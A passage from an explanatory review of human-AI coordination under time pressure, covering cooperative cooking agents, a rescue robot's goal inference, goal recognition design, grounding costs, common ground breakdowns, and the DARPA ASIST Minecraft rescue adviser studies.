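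Zhang and colleagues report 35.4% more reward than the average of the eight methods they compared, but this overstates the gain because some of those methods were weak. The next table shows the published scores with simulated partners, averaged over five kitchens and both starting positions.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Co-π-tree | 154 |
| Predicts the partner, but the action rules don't use the prediction | 155 |
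| No prediction of the partner | 145 |
| No repairs after the first version | 142 |
| CausalPlan | 144 |
| ProAgent | 142 |

Co-π-tree beat CausalPlan by only about 6%. Having GPT-4o reason about the partner while writing the rules seems to have helped, but checking the prediction during play added nothing with these partners. The check did seem to help with people. In a trial with 20 volunteers, the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, ahead of both versions that made less use of prediction, although not every difference was statistically significant.

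ProAgent didn't take part in that trial because its pauses to consult the language model were too long for people playing in real time. The trial therefore can't show whether slower, live reasoning would have made a better partner. BALI's updates were slow too. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might write better rules, but the finished code would run at about the same speed whichever model wrote it.

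The trade-off for Co-π-tree's speed is that it can't generate new strategies during the game. It did worst in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass things over a counter. Its rules can be too closely fitted to one practice partner's habits, such as when to leave an onion on the counter, and then fail with a partner who does it differently. Two people would probably notice the mismatch and sort it out.

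Neither BayesBeliefAgent nor Co-π-tree exchanges messages with its partner, so neither solves the problem of the cream piece that had to be rotated twice. To solve it, a program could store "cream piece, turned 90 degrees, agreed" outside the language model and add it to the model's input at the start of the next puzzle. The program would also need a rule for what counts as agreement, since an "ok" from someone who has given up asking questions is weak evidence that they understood.

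## Why is common ground hard to design when there are only seconds to act?

A program can keep a perfect record of what it has agreed with its partner and still act too late to help. Suppose two fire doors will close in eight seconds, one leading to the man and the other to the fuse box, and the robot can hold only one open. The rescuer is running down a corridor that leads to both doors, and for the first five seconds her movements would be the same whichever goal she had.

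At second 5 the routes part, and the robot then makes one observation a second. If each is worth as much as a step in the straight corridor, with β = 0.5 and an even prior, two observations take the robot to 0.88 and three take it to 0.95. It waits until it is at least 90% sure, so it needs three. Getting to the right door takes another two seconds:

help arrives = routes part + observations + response = 5 + 3 + 2 = 10

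The door has been shut for two seconds by then.

### Getting the evidence sooner

The table shows what the robot would gain from changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Routes part | Observations | Response | Help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| The robot responds instantly | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| It acts at 0.73 instead of 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| It starts with a prior of 0.8 for the true goal | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
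| The routes part earlier | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Even a robot that responded instantly would arrive only as the door closed. (One that consulted a language model as slow as BALI's would miss the deadline no matter how early the routes diverged.) Acting at 0.73 confidence would also get the robot there at second 8, but it would hold the wrong door 27% of the time. A better prior would get it there just as early without that risk, provided the prior is sound.

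Only the last change leaves any time to spare. Suppose a side passage to the fuse box leaves the corridor at a point she reaches at second 2, and is as short as the old route. If the building's managers open it and lock the old turning, her choice becomes clear three seconds sooner.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) turned this idea into a method in *Goal Recognition Design*. They measure a layout by its *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd), the largest number of steps someone on a shortest route can take before it is clear which goal they are heading for. If the rescuer takes one step a second, the change to the corridor cuts the wcd from 5 to 2.

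In one example, passengers enter an airport at one point and walk to either the domestic or the international gate. A passenger can go straight ahead for four steps before having to turn towards one of the gates, so the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 4. One well-placed barrier forces passengers for the two gates to set off in different directions, which reduces the wcd to 0 without making either gate further away.

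To calculate the wcd, a planner models two passengers who start together and head for different gates. Each step they take together counts slightly less than it would if they walked separately, but the difference is too small to justify a detour. The plan with the lowest total therefore keeps them together for as long as their shortest routes allow, and the wcd is the number of steps before they split up. To reduce it, the program tries blocking steps on the routes it has just found, and rejects any change that makes a gate harder to reach.

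Often there is nothing useful to block. In tests on four kinds of planning problem with a 30-minute limit, the faster version of the search found a reduction in 47% of one set of grid problems, 21% of another, 14% of the delivery problems and 9% of the word-building problems. When it found one, the average reduction was about three steps, except in the word-building problems, where it was one step.

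The wcd also covers only the first of the three numbers in the deadline calculation. It assumes that people take the shortest route, so a single step in a new direction is enough to identify their goal. With a real rescuer, the robot still needs its three observations. Keren's *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* extends the measure to people who take less efficient routes, but someone still has to specify how inefficient they are likely to be.

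In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 200 online workers find their way through small grids. A model trained on other players' moves predicted 84% of the moves in the test data, while one that assumed shortest routes predicted 71%. The researchers then used the trained model to redesign 30 grids, and gave the original and redesigned versions to another 200 workers. In the redesigned grids, people heading for different goals shared fewer moves, and a program could infer their goals from less of the path. Redesigns based on the trained model worked better than redesigns that assumed perfectly efficient players.

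These redesigns were drastic, however, with up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares. Each grid had only two goals, and every move was visible to the program.

A robot can make a person's movements easier to predict by rearranging the workspace before the work starts. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung and Roncone, 2024) describes a robot that sets out the objects and uses augmented reality to project "virtual obstacles" between them. It looks for the arrangement that makes reaches towards different objects least alike. In a cooking game and at a real table with a robot arm, the robot's predictions were more accurate and needed less training data than with other arrangements.

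A crew can't redesign a building during a fire, but it can choose where to leave the stretcher and which stairwell to enter by. A designer who blocks alternative routes in advance must also consider that fire may close the remaining one. A layout that reveals people's goals to a robot also reveals them to anyone else watching. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes the opposite aim, *goal privacy*, for cases where the observer is hostile.

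### The cost of checking

With the new layout, the robot reaches the door at second 7 and has one second to spare. That isn't long enough to ask the rescuer whether this is the right door.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described the time and effort such checks take in a 1991 chapter, *Grounding in Communication*. One partner has to work out what to say, get the other's attention and say it. The other has to take it in and understand it. The reply may be delayed, and repairing a misunderstanding takes extra effort. Clark and Brennan argued that people try to keep the total effort for both partners low, and that the easiest method depends on the medium. For example, a nod takes almost no effort face to face but is useless over a radio.

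Suppose the robot can confirm which door it means in two ways. It can say "second door" and wait for her to repeat it, which takes 3 seconds, or it can shine a light on the door and watch for her to nod, which takes 1.5. If the check fails, sorting out the confusion takes another 10 seconds. The average cost is then

time for the check + chance that it fails × 10

Suppose each check fails 5% of the time in good conditions, but speech fails 40% of the time in loud noise and the light 60% in thick smoke.

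| Conditions | Speech | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, clear air | 3.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Loud, clear air | 7.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Quiet, thick smoke | 3.5 s | 7.5 s |

A designer who tested both signals in a clear, quiet training hall would choose the light, which is the worse choice in smoke. The robot could switch between them, but then the rescuer would have to know which one to expect.

Interrupting a teammate to check something can also do more harm than the few seconds' delay. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, cite research on aviation accidents in which interruptions played a part. In some cases, air traffic controllers asked for information while the pilots were going through a checklist, and the pilots then missed critical steps.

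The usual remedy is to establish most of the common ground before the task starts. Klein and colleagues give the example of a relay runner who calls "stick" when passing the baton. The other runner puts a hand back at once because the two have rehearsed what the word means. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) recommend the same for people working with software agents. Teams would practise "plays", set patterns of joint action like those in a sports playbook, and agree in advance how much the agent may do and how much it should tell people when they are busy. These recommendations come from published research and two workshops with experts, so they still need a trial.

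Preparation also helps with the deadline. If the robot starts with a prior of 0.8 and the routes split at second 2, one observation is enough and it can be at the door by second 5, which leaves three seconds for a check. But a play only works if both partners recognise that it has started. If the rescuer is following the "casualty" play while the robot is following the "power" play, each will carry out its part quickly and confidently, and the wrong door will close.

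### How partners lose common ground without noticing

Klein and colleagues argue that joint work depends on *interpredictability*, which means that each partner can predict roughly what the others will do and has a duty to act predictably in turn. Partners who share a routine can also learn from what doesn't happen. If the routine is to shout on finding a casualty, silence from the next room means that it is empty.

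But silence can mislead them too. Gary Klein once arranged for a colleague, Dave, to give a talk in Vienna in his place. He asked an assistant, Veronica, to send Dave the "presentation". He meant the slides and the handouts for an exercise, but she took the word to mean the slides and sent only those. The mistake then went through the stages that Klein and colleagues call the *fundamental common ground breakdown*:

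1. Gary believed that Dave had the handouts.
2. Dave didn't have them and didn't know that they existed.
3. Dave therefore didn't ask for them.
4. Gary took this as a sign that Dave had everything he needed.

They found out the day before Dave left, when Gary noticed that he was still busy preparing material.

A robot that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule can make the same mistake. Suppose it knows the main stairs have collapsed and is 90% sure the rescuer knows too. It assumes that if she didn't know, she would ask for another way down 80% of the time. When she says nothing, it becomes 98% sure that she knows, and a second silence raises that to 99.6%. But someone who hasn't heard about the stairs has no reason to ask about another way down. Her silence is equally likely whether or not she knows, so the robot should have stayed at 90%.

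Asking a teammate a question doesn't always help. In a flight simulator, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make that wing lighter and the aircraft harder to fly, so he asked the first officer, who was at the controls, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. When they watched the recording, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly but he had been able to keep it level. He had also assumed that the others already knew about the leak.

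Klein and colleagues use a ladder described by Clark to explain which evidence to trust. Someone who receives a message has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Evidence of a later step is also evidence of the earlier ones, but not the reverse. If the rescuer turns away from the main stairs, she has probably understood the warning, whereas a receipt from her radio shows only that the message reached the radio.

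One remedy is to have people report back what they have understood. Klein and colleagues doubt this would have worked with Veronica, because she would have mentioned the handouts only if she had been unsure about them, and in that case she would have asked. They think it would have helped more if Gary had told her the purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session Gary had run in Scotland. She could then have worked out what he needed.

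Explaining the purpose takes longer than giving an order, so a fire crew has to hear it before going in. Even then, Klein and colleagues consider some breakdowns in common ground inevitable. Partners often notice a breakdown only when somebody does something baffling, and their first reaction may be to explain it away. A display like the four buttons in the helicopter trials lets a crew correct the machine's estimate of what they are doing, but it wouldn't reveal errors in the machine's estimate of what they know.

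### When people adapt to the machine

A machine's model of a person can also go out of date because the person adapts to the machine. Suppose the robot has watched the rescuer glance back at it 100 times, and 80 of those times she wanted the stretcher, so it starts bringing the stretcher whenever she glances back. She soon learns that the robot comes readily, often before she has looked, and begins to glance back mainly when she wants it to stay put. Now she wants the stretcher only one time in five when she glances back.

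After 20 more glances, 84 of the 120 the robot has seen meant "bring it", so it still estimates the probability at 70%, when the true figure is 20%. Its old observations were accurate, but they describe how she behaved before it started responding.

The robot could count only the last 20 glances, which would bring its estimate down to about 20%. But with so few glances, a run of unusual cases could easily shift the estimate by ten percentage points. Quick updating also makes the robot's behaviour less predictable, which makes it harder for its human teammate to learn. If both keep changing in response to each other, they may never settle on what a glance means.

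The experiments already described give some evidence that people adapt. Players in the kitchen game learned which path a rigid agent kept to and left it clear, and some people solving puzzles with GPT-4.1 started using its code numbers. The layout experiments don't test this, because no machine responded to the players. Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge that they assume behaviour stays the same, which lets them learn a model from past games.

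TALENTS, the kitchen agent that sorts partners by strategy, can follow a partner who switches between known strategies, but it can't learn a strategy that people invent in response to it. For a crew, the simplest precaution may be to change the robot's responses only between missions, when someone can tell the rescuer what has changed. The robot would then sometimes repeat a mistake for the rest of a fire, but she would know to expect it.

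### Keeping a shared plan through a handover

Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami on which everyone had the plan but some didn't know the reason for it. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the first air traffic control centre. He was also responsible for about 30 other aircraft, so he then turned his attention to them.

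When the flight passed to the next control centre, the controller there rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the original one. The captain agreed, assuming the controller knew about the storms. But the controller was concentrating on other traffic and didn't have full information about the weather. The aircraft was trapped behind the storms and circled until it was running low on fuel. The crew then flew through the bad weather to land.

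In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the second controller received the plan without the belief that supported it, so he couldn't tell that changing the route would defeat the plan's purpose. The same could happen if the rescuer's air alarm sounds and a second firefighter takes over. If the robot reports only "stretcher needed in the bedroom", the second firefighter can't tell whether the man is still there or has climbed out of the window since the request was made.

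The flight lost what Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, call *coordination continuity*, the extent to which partners keep a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on. They describe a cycle of build, act, drift and rebuild. Partners establish an understanding and act on it, circumstances change until it no longer fits, and the partners have to restore it. Written goals and plans can make the drift harder to notice, because the text stays the same while its significance changes.

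More notes may therefore not help. Lindley and colleagues cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving software agents files of background information made them more expensive to run and generally didn't improve their success at tasks. Lindley and colleagues suggest tracking the status of each record and checking the shared understanding when an outdated one could do real damage. Their framework is based on studies of two teams and their own experience, and they have not yet tested it on new cases. It also concerns office and scientific work that people pick up hours or days later.

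For a rescue, one could shorten this to a rule that every request includes its reason and a condition that cancels it, as in "stretcher for the man in the bedroom, unless he gets out". That takes a few more seconds to say, and the message may still not get through. The crew would also have to decide which requests need this detail, since a newcomer can't listen to the whole history of the fire.

The robot also has to announce its own changes of plan. According to Klein and colleagues, the basic agreement between partners includes not dropping out without saying so. If the robot revises its estimate and leaves the stretcher to go and cut the power without telling the rescuer, the change may be sensible, but the rescuer will still be waiting for its help.

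### Software advisers in timed rescue missions

The largest human trials relevant to these problems come from Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. ASIST built a series of rescue missions in Minecraft. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) calls the version used in the third study the best documented so far.

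Teams of three searched a partly collapsed building for victims and carried them to the right place for treatment. The medic could identify injuries, the engineer could clear rubble, and the transporter could detect victims from outside a room and moved fastest. Each mission began with two minutes of planning, followed by 15 minutes of play, according to *TRIBE* (2026), which uses the teams' recorded conversations to predict their performance.

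Huang and colleagues' *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3* describes an experiment to see whether software could model a team well enough to decide when to give advice and when to hold it back. Six research groups each built a software adviser. Some teams had one of these advisers, and others had a human adviser or none. The software could follow everything the players did and what was in their view. It could also use the results of tests the players had taken beforehand, including one of their sense of direction, but it wasn't given the victims' locations.

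In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the advisers' text messages by content and compared the share of each kind that a team received with its score in the second of its two missions. The last row of the table comes from a companion analysis of the same missions, *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023).

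| Kind of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful information, such as a shortcut | 3% | 0.32 |
| Progress of the mission | 7% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | 30% | −0.24 |
| What a player seemed to think or need | 14% | −0.08 |

The advisers seem to have sent messages too often. In one mission, a team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and praise for adapting its behaviour 11 times. Those two messages alone arrived every 18 seconds on average. Williams and colleagues suggest that such messages may have distracted people.

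The last row matters most for intent inference because those messages stated what the software had inferred about someone's mind. The proportion of a team's messages that were of this kind had almost no relationship with its score. But when Williams and colleagues used the number of these messages instead, teams that received more of them scored lower (−0.29) and rescued fewer critically injured victims (−0.24). One of these messages told a player that they seemed to need help with a victim and should ask for it, which the player may well have known already.

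That doesn't show that the messages did harm. An adviser has more reason to say that someone seems to need help when a team is struggling, so low scores may have caused the messages. The six advisers also differed in many ways, and one that sent more useful information may also have timed its messages better. Even the strongest correlation in the table, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

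Both analyses compare advised teams with one another, not with teams that had a human adviser or none, so they can't establish whether the software raised scores. Williams and colleagues mention some evidence from other work that such advisers can improve performance. In their own results, the clearest sign of a benefit is that teams that received more messages of all kinds rescued victims slightly sooner after finding them (a correlation of −0.20 between messages and time to rescue).

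*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that advisers in ASIST could do their job, perhaps even do it best, without reasoning about anyone's mind. The messages support this, since an adviser needs only a clock to say that three minutes are left and only a count of victims to say that five are waiting for transport. A better test would give one player information that another needs and lacks, and make the score depend on whether the adviser notices.

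### Measuring common ground without interrupting

Researchers need to measure common ground to know whether an adviser has improved it. The direct way is to interrupt people and ask. Schneider paused the simulator and asked drone crews to rank their priorities, and Chen and colleagues interrupted people during the map task to ask what they were thinking. Nobody can do that in the eight seconds before a door closes, and even in training, the question may remind people to check something they had overlooked.

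A machine can instead treat what people do as evidence of what they believe. In the collapsed-stairs example, the robot is 90% sure that the rescuer knows the stairs are blocked. Suppose she takes a step towards them, which she would do 70% of the time if she thought they were open and 10% of the time if she knew they were blocked. The probability that she doesn't know rises from 10% to 44%. A second step raises it to 84%, and the robot should call out without waiting for a third.

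*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to teams in a simulated rescue. Its model aims to detect when teammates' beliefs have diverged, using one hidden variable for the team's shared understanding and a separate one for what each person believes. Lindley and colleagues cite similar work by Seo and colleagues on simulated healthcare teams.

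These methods estimate whether partners believe the same things, which isn't quite common ground. To detect common ground, the robot has to look for actions that make sense only if she is relying on it. She probably expects the stretcher if she clears a space beside the man before it arrives, and probably doesn't if she starts dragging him out alone.

One could turn this into a running score. Before each joint step, the robot records its predictions of what she will do and what she expects it to do, then checks both against what happens. The score needs a baseline because much of the work is predictable. If knowing the routine alone would give 70% correct predictions, a robot that gets 80% has closed only a third of the gap to 100%. If the teammates talk, the score can include that too, as *TRIBE* does with transcripts, though a drop in talk is hard to interpret, as it was in the GPT-4.1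 puzzles.

Researchers can check such a score in training by creating the gap themselves. *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* used another Minecraft rescue task in this way. Software agents had to infer what each player had been taught in training and predict which type of victim the player would rescue next. The researchers knew the right answers and also compared the agents with one another and with human observers. A fire crew could tell only one partner that the stairs are blocked and time how long the score takes to fall. If it takes six seconds, the score is still useful in the debriefing but comes too late for the robot to use it in deciding which door to hold.
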